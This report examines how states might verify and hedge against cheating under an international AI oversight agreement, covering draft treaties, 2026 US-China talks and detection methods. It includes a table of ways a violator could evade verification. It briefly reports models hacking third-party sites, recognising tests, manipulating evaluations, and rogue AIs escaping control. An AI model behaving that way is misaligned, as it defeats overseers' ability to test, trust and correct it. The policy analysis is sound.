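# Defences against a rival's AI under an international oversight agreement

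## What an AI oversight agreement is, and where talks stand

An AI oversight agreement is a pact between states that limits some AI development and lets each side check that the others comply. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. Researchers and advocacy groups have drafted several, and the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, spent part of the year talking about AI risks. But signing an agreement would not remove the fear that makes states want one, and governments with the means would probably keep preparing for a rival that cheats.

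Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. For a year, inspectors visit the data centres each side has declared and find nothing wrong. Each government now knows a good deal about the other's declared sites, but not whether there are undeclared ones. Neither has evidence of cheating, but a country that hid its violations carefully would also pass these inspections. So each government keeps the agreement and starts asking what it would need if the other turned out to be lying.

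Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, took this doubt as the starting point for any pact. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argued that slowing down makes sense for either country only if it is fairly confident that the other has slowed too. On this view, verification (the methods parties use to check that others keep an agreement) cannot be perfect. The realistic aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice. A government still has to decide what to do about the remaining chance of undetected cheating.

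### The basic terms

Each side fears the other's offensive AI capability, meaning an AI system's ability to help a state attack another, for example by breaking into computers, designing weapons or directing forces. A defensive countermeasure is anything a state prepares to detect, block, withstand or respond to that capability. The term is deliberately broad and includes both repairing the software that runs a power grid and planning for retaliation.

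Hedging means keeping an agreement while preparing in case the other side breaks it. A hedging state complies with the limits and spends its money on things they do not cover. Breakout means leaving the agreement, openly or secretly, and moving quickly to acquire the capability it forbids. A state could announce its withdrawal and begin a banned training run the next morning, or it could start the run in a hidden facility while inspectors kept visiting the declared ones. For the other side, the main difference is how much notice it gets.

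AI is more thoroughly dual use than most weapons technology. It serves both civilian and military ends, and both defence and attack. A model that finds flaws in its owner's software for the owner to fix can find the same flaws in a rival's. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, each disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites, though neither company had set out to attack anyone. It would therefore be very hard to write a treaty that banned "offensive AI" and allowed the rest. Instead, the published proposals mostly limit the computing power that goes into a model, the general level of capability, or the speed at which capability rises.

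### What the proposals would limit

The strictest proposals ban superintelligence outright. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines artificial superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce such a system, the draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of training) and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance to a new international agency, which could monitor them and order a pause. Smaller runs would need no approval.

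A second rule covers hardware. Any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. This rule complements the first. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of an undeclared cluster just under the limit could do small experiments freely but would struggle to train anything large.

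The ban would also constrain defenders. Under the draft, any unauthorised development beyond the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a state that trained a large model without permission could not justify it by saying the model was only for protecting its networks. The agency's executive council could grant exceptions by a two-thirds vote. The draft lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. It does not list cyber defence, but its wording allows for other uses that the agency's director judges safe.

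A milder kind of agreement sets a computing threshold above which development needs oversight but remains legal. The Existential Risk Observatory, a research and advocacy group, worked out a version in 2025 called the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would use computing power as a first filter to pick out models that might be dangerous. Public AI safety institutes would then test those models at intervals during development, with partial or full access to their inner workings, while auditors examined the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused.

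Governments could keep building powerful defensive systems under such a treaty, provided the systems passed evaluation. But the group wants the treaty to cover military models as well as civilian ones. A defence ministry would have to show evaluators a system whose value may depend on a rival not knowing how it works, so much would depend on who the evaluators worked for.

The newest idea is a negotiated slowing of the frontier, meaning the most advanced AI models. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the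 letter, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers did not define how pacing would work, and neither company adopted a formal pause. Both had stopped training their new models after the July hacking incidents, but they largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards.

Wagman suggested filling the gap with warning signs that the parties would agree on in advance, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, or an unusual jump in computing use. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before anyone reached it. This looks easier to negotiate than a permanent limit on the pace of development, but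 it may be harder to verify. A jump in computing use might be visible from outside, but a model's attempt to manipulate its evaluations would appear first in the developer's own records, and a rival government would need some reason to believe the developer's account of them.

### The talks of 2026

Talks have not reached any of these designs. After US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI without giving a date. The US government at first issued no similar statement, as the American think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

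On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and suggested a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover export controls on advanced chips, one of Beijing's biggest concerns in AI (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described the two countries' first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

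Expectations of anything stronger were low. On September 8, Bessent had already dismissed a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In a post that many observers read as Beijing's terms for the talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked for a line between real security threats and mere technological competition, and for the United States to prove that any rules would bind American companies first.

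Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and the American and Chinese governments announced the results in almost identical words, which ChinaTechNews quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. (The American text says "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The White House promised that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council said it would take place in November.

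Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, pointed out that neither the dialogue nor the channel restrains AI development or includes verification or enforcement, so they are not arms control. Lonergan classed them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make a state's actions easier for a rival to interpret. The September deal therefore lacks both parts of an oversight agreement, a limit and a means of checking compliance.

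It also fell short of what sympathetic outsiders had asked for. Before the talks the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggested five results:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat
- a working group on pacing
- a joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI
- a statement by the two presidents on loss of control

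The incident channel is close to the first. The dialogue could grow into the third, but the announcements do not mention pacing or define a threat.

The channel was still vague two months later. Bessent had said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. As of November 17, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a well-run channel would help mainly with accidents, because a government secretly building an AI system for attack would have no reason to report it.

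Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on November 19, but whether that was the promised November exchange depends on what counts as one. On November 10, Bessent had said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue and that the United States expected to trade best practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan included no commitment to slow development. After the November 19 meeting, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

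Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, does not mention a separate session of the dialogue, and neither does BigGo Finance. Officials may have held one quietly, or the leaders' conversation may have taken its place. No announced result goes beyond the guardrails remark and the understanding on military decisions.

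That understanding widens one from 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the new version would work. Even a written version would be hard to verify, because an outside observer can count missiles but cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what the software recommended.

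Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before Shenzhen, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants it to cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks would go further than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed, but the compact is still a goal for the 2027 negotiations.

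There is no verified AI agreement to observe, so how states would act under one has to be inferred from older treaties and from how governments behave today. In the same interview in which Bessent described the understanding on military AI, he called the American labs' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he linked to cyberattacks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former US officials had already recommended the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is not strictly hedging, because there is no agreement to hedge against, but it suggests that a government that counts on its AI lead for protection would find it hard to accept a cap on AI without something to replace that lead.

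## How a violation could go unseen, and how much warning there would be

A state could break an AI agreement through secret or open breakout, or by adapting a permitted civilian model for attack. A large secret project leaves the most evidence for inspectors to find, because it needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and staff who might talk. Adapting a civilian model may leave almost no evidence.

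### Hiding the chips

A secret project starts with AI chips that inspectors do not know about. Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, so auditors could try to count the chips where they are made. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposed that the United States and China make the main producers hand over detailed records of production and sales. Auditors would compare the total with the chips in declared projects and use satellite images and electricity data as a further check.

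Even a small error in such an audit could leave enough chips unaccounted for to allow a violation. Suppose a country owns a million advanced chips and auditors account for 99% of them, which would be a very good result given breakages, resales and patchy old records. The missing 1% is 10,000 chips. The 16 H100s that Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty would leave undeclared need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, while 10,000 H100s would need a little over a day.

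A determined state could also widen the gap on purpose. It could manufacture chips secretly or stockpile ordinary chips that were legal to buy, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) pointed out in *Part III* of a series on secure AI hardware. Stockpiling would be easiest before an agreement took effect, so chip accounting would work much better if it started years before the limits it was meant to support.

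### Finding the building

A large cluster of hidden chips would be hard to miss on a public grid, because 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But the 10,000 missing chips would draw only about 13 megawatts. The same paper cites an estimate that roughly 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a building that housed the missing chips would not stand out by its size.

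The state might not use the public grid. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government with naval reactors could probably power a large site covertly. The energy efficiency of chips is also improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued, chips three years newer would do the work of those 100,000 H100s on about 32 megawatts.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that a state can use without the suspect's permission, and ways to evade each.

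| Method | What it could reveal | How a violator could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling units, deliveries of equipment, waste heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy monitoring | Power use typical of a large cluster | Mask the load, or put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs records | A surge in chip imports | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
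| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Sites and projects unknown to outsiders | Impose secrecy and keep the staff small |

Each trick is plausible alone, but a violator would have to make all of them work at once. An underground site with its own reactor still needs builders, engineers and a supply of chips, and every extra precaution means more people know about it. Most proposals therefore combine several detection methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight sets of proposals and found a lot of overlap, with six including satellites and five including whistleblower protections. The paper acknowledges that this overlap does not show that the methods still work as the forbidden amount of computing shrinks.

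Inspectors probably could not reliably find small secret computing clusters. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) catalogued 28 ways to check a ban on AI research and concluded that secret data centres were the hardest problem. Scher cited an earlier finding that developers needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips to come up with about half of the new techniques in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty lets anyone own the equivalent of 16 H100s without declaring them, and Scher knew of no method that could reliably find every cluster of even eight.

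A state could do a good deal of forbidden research on hardware that nobody would notice. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the state would eventually have to test its results on a bigger cluster, which satellites and power meters could help detect.

Before then, the best evidence would come from people. Scher judged whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work likely to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are able to advance frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence service to notice if a group of them disappeared. Rewards could encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and an AI agreement could add asylum for an informant's family. But a government that controls its citizens' communications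 can stop them from contacting an inspector, so Wasil and colleagues suggested regular face-to-face interviews.

A tip also has to lead to a search. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which that state has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no state has ever demanded one. Governments could be just as reluctant to use the same rule in an AI agreement.

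### Inside a declared data centre

The violator might instead misuse chips that inspectors already know about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), another draft treaty, would require continuous checks at declared sites by inspectors and by instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. It would also allow limits on how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to share results constantly, while inference (running a finished model) requires much less sharing. Slow connections would therefore obstruct banned training without affecting most permitted use. If the agreement's technical body still could not rule out prohibited use, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

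*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checking for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that record things like power use. In the sensor version, the owner declares what the chips did, and a trusted cluster repeats parts of the work to check the declaration. Inspectors then compare the declared computing with the total implied by the power readings. If the declared work accounts for only 70% of that total, the other 30% went to something undeclared.

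The other three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues thought that any one of the six layers could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. They also expected that violators could get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress on them. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on the human layers, whose effectiveness nobody can measure in advance.

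Aarne and Petrie examined a more ambitious technology, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip would produce verifiable statements about what the chip had done and what it would do in future, for example that it would never join a training run above an agreed size. A rival could check these statements without seeing the model or the data.

The device is the weak point, because a violator could corrupt it at the factory, divert it to a secret site or tamper with it after installation. Rival states would also have to trust its design. One suggestion is to put two security processors in series, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ.

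To catch corrupted batches, Aarne and Petrie suggested exhaustively testing about one finished device in a thousand. If the test never misses a bad device, the chance of catching at least one out of *n* is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which is about 1% for ten bad devices, 63% for 1,000, and above 99.99% for 10,000. Cameras and resident observers at the factory would improve those odds, but the check works much better against a large hidden training cluster than against a handful of chips. Aarne and Petrie think a few compromised chips would allow forbidden fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or forbidden use, and a single one might be enough to carry a powerful model out of the monitored system.

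The AI Frontiers commentary proposes a whole-lab inspection that could begin without any of this hardware. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and computing records. Most of the companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, and they keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could start with the largest computing jobs and ask what each was for. They could also check how long AI agents work without supervision and what skills a training dataset is meant to teach, neither of which a power meter can measure.

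One objection to inspection is that it could expose trade secrets. The commentary replies that these secrets are already leaking through staff who change jobs, bribed insiders and hacked networks, so inspection would do the companies little harm. That may be true of the commercial labs, but it is less convincing for a defence ministry, which has more to lose and usually guards its secrets better.

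Whole-lab inspection also covers only the labs that inspectors know about. To find hidden labs, the commentary relies on counting chips, which has the problem of the missing 1%. It concedes that either government could refuse access or later revoke it. If one government revoked access, the other would at least know that something had changed.

### Turning a permitted model to attack

A state could also violate the agreement while declaring all its chips and admitting all inspectors. It could take a legal civilian model, train it a little more on breaking into networks, and give it better tools. This could require a tiny amount of computing compared with the original training.

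Some of the limits now under discussion would not cover this. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing shared safety limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December, welcoming the data but noting that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

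Models with about the same pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compared two such models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, whose capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A state could improve its AI's hacking skill by a similar amount without changing the pretraining loss its rival was monitoring.

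A developer could also manipulate the perplexity score. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) pointed out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still favoured perplexity limits as one part of a larger scheme.

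Inspectors could also test models for unexplained gains in ability, or use software to scan what users ask the models to do. Scher listed both methods but cautioned that models increasingly recognise tests and that users can disguise their requests.

Even with perfect records, inspectors might be unable to tell whether there had been a violation. Training a model to find software flaws helps with both defence and attack, so they would still have to guess the purpose of the training.

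### What inspection costs the inspected state

They could guess better if they saw the model's instructions, the networks it works on and the plans it is part of, but no government would show a rival all that. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses two earlier political science studies to explain why this problem makes so many agreements fail.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) describes a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspection has to reveal enough to convince a rival that a state is complying, but not so much that the rival could use what it learns against the state. An inspector checking that an army lacks one kind of weapon may learn which other kinds it has. With AI, an inspector who studied the model guarding a military network could learn which attacks it fails to stop. If one side needs more inspection to be reassured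 than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach a deal, even when both would be better off with one.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspectors have to look more closely when outsiders can't easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. That closer look exposes more that has nothing to do with the agreement if the technology is deeply integrated into the country's economy and armed forces. Arms control has its best chance with technologies whose uses are easy to distinguish and that are not much integrated, and its worst with the reverse.

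General-purpose AI is close to the worst case because the same model can answer customers' letters, plan an army's supplies and search for flaws in software. Katzke and Futerman accepted this and concluded that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

Katzke and Futerman were more hopeful about overseeing superintelligence. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can find and most civilian AI work does not need. No economy depends on superintelligence, because nobody has built it. States could also keep their largest training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspecting the clusters would not expose the military systems. And because the danger would be so great, Katzke and Futerman expected states to accept more exposure and less certainty than they would for an ordinary weapon.

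This argument works best for a strict ban. The project stands out mainly for its size, but the leading companies also train commercial models in enormous data centres. If an agreement stops all training on that scale, a running cluster is evidence of a violation. If it allows large commercial models under supervision, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would, inspectors have to find out what the training is for.

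Katzke and Futerman also noted in a footnote that their case would be weaker if training were spread across many sites or if algorithms needed much less computing power. Their argument does not apply to adapted civilian models or specialised military systems, which they would leave to separate agreements.

Technology might ease the trade-off. Aarne and Petrie's guarantee processors, and the network taps that Baker and colleagues studied, could confirm compliance while revealing little else. Whole-lab inspection would reveal more, and the case for it depends on that exposure not mattering much. For the next few years, a government would probably have to admit inspectors it does not want or rely on devices it cannot fully trust.

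### How much warning there would be

Warning time is the period between a rival detecting a violation and the violator being able to use what it has built. Suppose a secret project needs 24 months and the rival detects it after nine, leaving 15 months to respond. If AI systems did enough of the research to triple its speed, the project would take only eight months. If detection still took nine, the rival would have no warning, because the violator would finish a month before anyone knew.

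In an open breakout, the warning time starts on the day the state withdraws, so none of it is lost to slow detection. But a sensible violator would not withdraw until it had its chips and data centres in place, and perhaps not until it had done the small-scale research as well. It is unclear how long the rest would take. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as open questions how long a country would need to produce its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. A state that adapts a civilian model might give no useful warning, because most of what it needs already exists.

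The best public evidence that the work is getting faster comes from OpenAI. Alongside the proposal for shared limits, Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code that was not used in training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Loss would take about four and a half years to fall by 0.1 at the old rate, and less than eight months at the new one.

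Pachocki expects more of this. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in how developers train models as early as 2027.

The sevenfold cut in warning time suggested by the graph is uncertain. The data come from one company, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentioned the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted that it was, but noted that OpenAI's test sample is small.

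Broader measures of capability also show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a later METR note. METR suggests this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

The sharpest criticism came from a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the jump is a company catching up, and AI need not have sped up the research at all. This is compatible with Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, in which pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then improved sharply.

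But the catching-up story is not very comforting for a state worried about breakout. In it, a developer accumulated ideas for two years and then used them to build much stronger models within about half a year. A violator could do the same on purpose by doing the research quietly on small clusters and saving the large, visible training runs for the end.

For now, such a project would still need human researchers. The leading companies are trying to automate their research, but Scher wrote in June 2026 that people remained important to it. Scher expected AI systems to take on substantially more of the work within several years. By the time an agreement took effect, they would probably be doing much of the research, and perhaps all of it.

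Scher observed that once AI can do the research, a secret project needs only computing power. It would then move faster. It would also be harder to find, because the best chance of finding it comes from the doubts, gossip and disappearances of the people who work on it, and it would employ far fewer of them.

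## Why states that can afford it prepare anyway

A government that has signed an AI agreement could trust the inspectors and spend its money on something else. The case for preparing anyway has four premises:

- inspectors can miss a violation
- a missed violation could be disastrous
- defences take time to build, so a state that waits for proof may start too late
- no higher authority will rescue the victim

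If all four claims are true, a state with the means should start preparing its defences while the agreement still holds. Some of the claims are better supported than others, and much depends on what the cheater is building.

### Testing the premises

The easiest reason to accept is that inspection has limits. Small computing clusters and adapted civilian models are hard to find, and a determined state would try to hide them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a violator might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, on top of the billions it spends on AI.

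It is less clear how much harm a missed violation would do. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, noted that governments learned during the Cold War to distinguish Soviet cheating that mattered militarily from cheating that only cast doubt on Moscow's honesty. A secret training run that gave a rival a slightly better hacking model might also make little military difference.

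*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes two disclosures by Anthropic that show how much the threat from a rival's AI could vary. In April 2026 the company announced that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. A hostile state that had such a list to itself could exploit the flaws until someone else found them. The other disclosure, in November 2025, was of a less alarming spying campaign. A Chinese state-sponsored group had Anthropic's Claude Code do 80 to 90% of the work of attacking about 30 organisations, but only about four of the break-ins succeeded. Models have become much more capable since then, so a cheater could probably do better now.

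The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in 2024, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, that whoever controls the first superintelligence may gain enough power to stop everyone else from building one.

Whether a state can safely wait depends on how long its defences take to build compared with its warning time. With 15 months' warning, it can put off anything that takes six, but not a three-year job, which replacing the control systems of an old power grid might well be. AI could speed up the defender's work as well as the attacker's, which weakens the case for starting early. But a state that keeps the agreement gives up the most powerful models, and it may need one to defend itself. Dodge and Hochberg wrote that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". If they are right, a state that complied could not start building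 its most important defence until the agreement had failed.

A victim could turn for help to the United Nations Security Council, which Roberts described as the court of last resort for the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties. The United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could not act against either of them. A treaty can also oblige its members to help directly, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for victims of a chemical attack. But governments tend to act when a violation threatens them. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's.

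Iraq eventually faced a tough response when the Security Council set up a special commission to disarm it after the 1991 Gulf War. A small country that cheated on an AI agreement might face something similar, because the great powers would want to act and would have the votes to do so. If a great power cheated, its victim would largely be on its own.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a government puts the probability that its rival cheats at 0.1, and the probability that cheating escapes timely detection at 0.2. A violation that escapes causes a loss of 1,000 units, and one that inspectors catch in time causes none. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 units. Defences that cost 5 units and cut this loss by 60% save 12 on average, for an expected net gain of 7.

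The result is fairly robust, but a large enough change in any one of the numbers would reverse it.

| What changes | Value in the example | Preparing stops paying if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the rival cheats | 0.1 | below about 0.042 |
| Probability that cheating escapes timely detection | 0.2 | below about 0.083 |
| Loss from a violation that escapes | 1,000 | below about 417 |
| Share of the loss that defences prevent | 60% | below 25% |
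| Cost of the defences | 5 | above 12 |

Smaller changes can also reverse this result if they happen together. Better inspection would catch more violations and probably discourage some. If it halved both the chance of a violation and the chance that one goes undetected, the defences would save only 3 and would no longer be worth their cost. Spending on verification can therefore replace some spending on defence.

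The table also leaves out the rival's reaction. If the rival mistakes the defences for preparations to attack, it may become more likely to cheat. Defences reduce a government's loss from a violation that escapes detection from 1,000 to 400, so they are still worth building if they make cheating slightly more likely. But if the probability of cheating rises above about 0.19, nearly double the original figure, the government would be better off without them.

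Defences could also make a rival less likely to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that good verification would make an agreement more stable by making it harder for a cheater to build a large lead, which lowers the expected value of cheating. Good defences should have a similar effect, since they reduce what the cheater can do with its lead. If they cut the probability of cheating to 0.05, the government's total expected cost would fall from 20 to 9, including the price of the defences.

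Expected values also leave out attitudes to risk. People pay more for home insurance than it pays out on average because they could not bear the loss of their house, and a government might pay more than 12 for the same reason.

### What happens after detection

The example assumes that catching a violation in time solves the problem. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, challenged this assumption in his January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" The arms control debate was then about how to detect violations, above all secret nuclear tests. Iklé asked what a state would do once it had caught a violator, because the risk of detection will not deter a violator that expects to gain more from cheating than it will lose from the response. He had already examined this problem for the RAND Corporation in *The Violation of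 Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960).

Roberts reviewed the responses that Iklé had considered. World opinion would not achieve much, because "memory is so short". Economic and political sanctions would be hard to sustain, because the injured country might not want to risk more promising long-term policies to punish something already done.

That left military measures, which Iklé divided into restorative and punitive. Restorative measures would return the injured state to its position before the agreement, for instance by resuming tests it had given up. They deter poorly, because a cheater gains if undetected and is no worse off if caught. With punitive measures, the injured state would rearm on a scale that left the cheater worse off in the long run. This would require a "double sacrifice", since the injured state would spend more on its defence and also risk a faster arms race. Iklé doubted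 that governments would be willing to make it.

With AI, even restoration might fail. If a rival has secretly trained a forbidden model for nine months, the victim can resume its own training but starts nine months behind. The gap could widen if the model is already speeding up the rival's research.

If the response in the worked example fails in half of the cases that inspectors catch in time, the chance that a violation does its full damage rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the defences save 36. On these assumptions, the defences would still save 30 even if inspectors caught every violation in time, so better inspection alone can't remove the reason to prepare.

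The victim may also struggle to persuade anyone else. In the "Yellow Rain" affair of the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and many US allies did not believe it. Roberts added that governments may dispute evidence because that is more convenient than acting on it.

A quarrel over nuclear testing shows that this is still a problem. Zhang (2026), in *Washington accusations condemned by Beijing*, reported that a senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, had accused China of conducting secret nuclear explosions and said that the United States would resume testing on an "equal basis". Resuming tests in response would be very close to Iklé's restorative measure. China's foreign ministry called the accusation unfounded and said that Washington was inventing charges to evade its own obligations.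 A forbidden fine-tuning run could be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground, because it might leave only an odd pattern in a data centre's logs.

### Bengio's Plan B

*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) makes the best-known argument for preparing defensive AI alongside regulation. The argument rests on the claims that regulation is not foolproof and that the stakes are extreme.

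Bengio expected gaps in regulation and concluded that "humanity needs a Plan B" beyond it. Some countries may have weak rules or none. Competition may lead companies and armed forces to neglect safety. Terrorists and criminals may break the rules on purpose, and others may break them through carelessness. The rules themselves may be badly designed or arrive too late, since nobody yet knows the best way to evaluate catastrophic risks from AI. Even if regulation made a catastrophe very unlikely, Bengio considered the "tiniest probability" of a nuclear war, a potent bioweapon or human extinction unacceptable.

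Hostile states are only part of the worry. Bengio's main subject was "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether a person gave them those goals or they escaped human control. A government that prepared only for a rival's attack would overlook systems that escaped control. Some defences, such as securing networks, would help against both threats.

If the possible loss in the worked example is a million instead of a thousand, preparing is worthwhile even when the chance of cheating is only about one in 24,000. It then hardly matters whether the rival is trustworthy, as long as the defences work. But if nothing can stop a superintelligent attacker, preparing prevents none of the loss, however large it is.

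The same reasoning applies to the defences themselves. Bengio thought that an enemy smarter than humans would require AI helpers that were too, and acknowledged that nobody knows how to build such helpers and guarantee that they won't go rogue. If even the tiniest probability of catastrophe is unacceptable, that includes the probability that the defensive system causes one. The argument therefore supports patching software or stockpiling vaccines much better than it supports building a superhuman defender.

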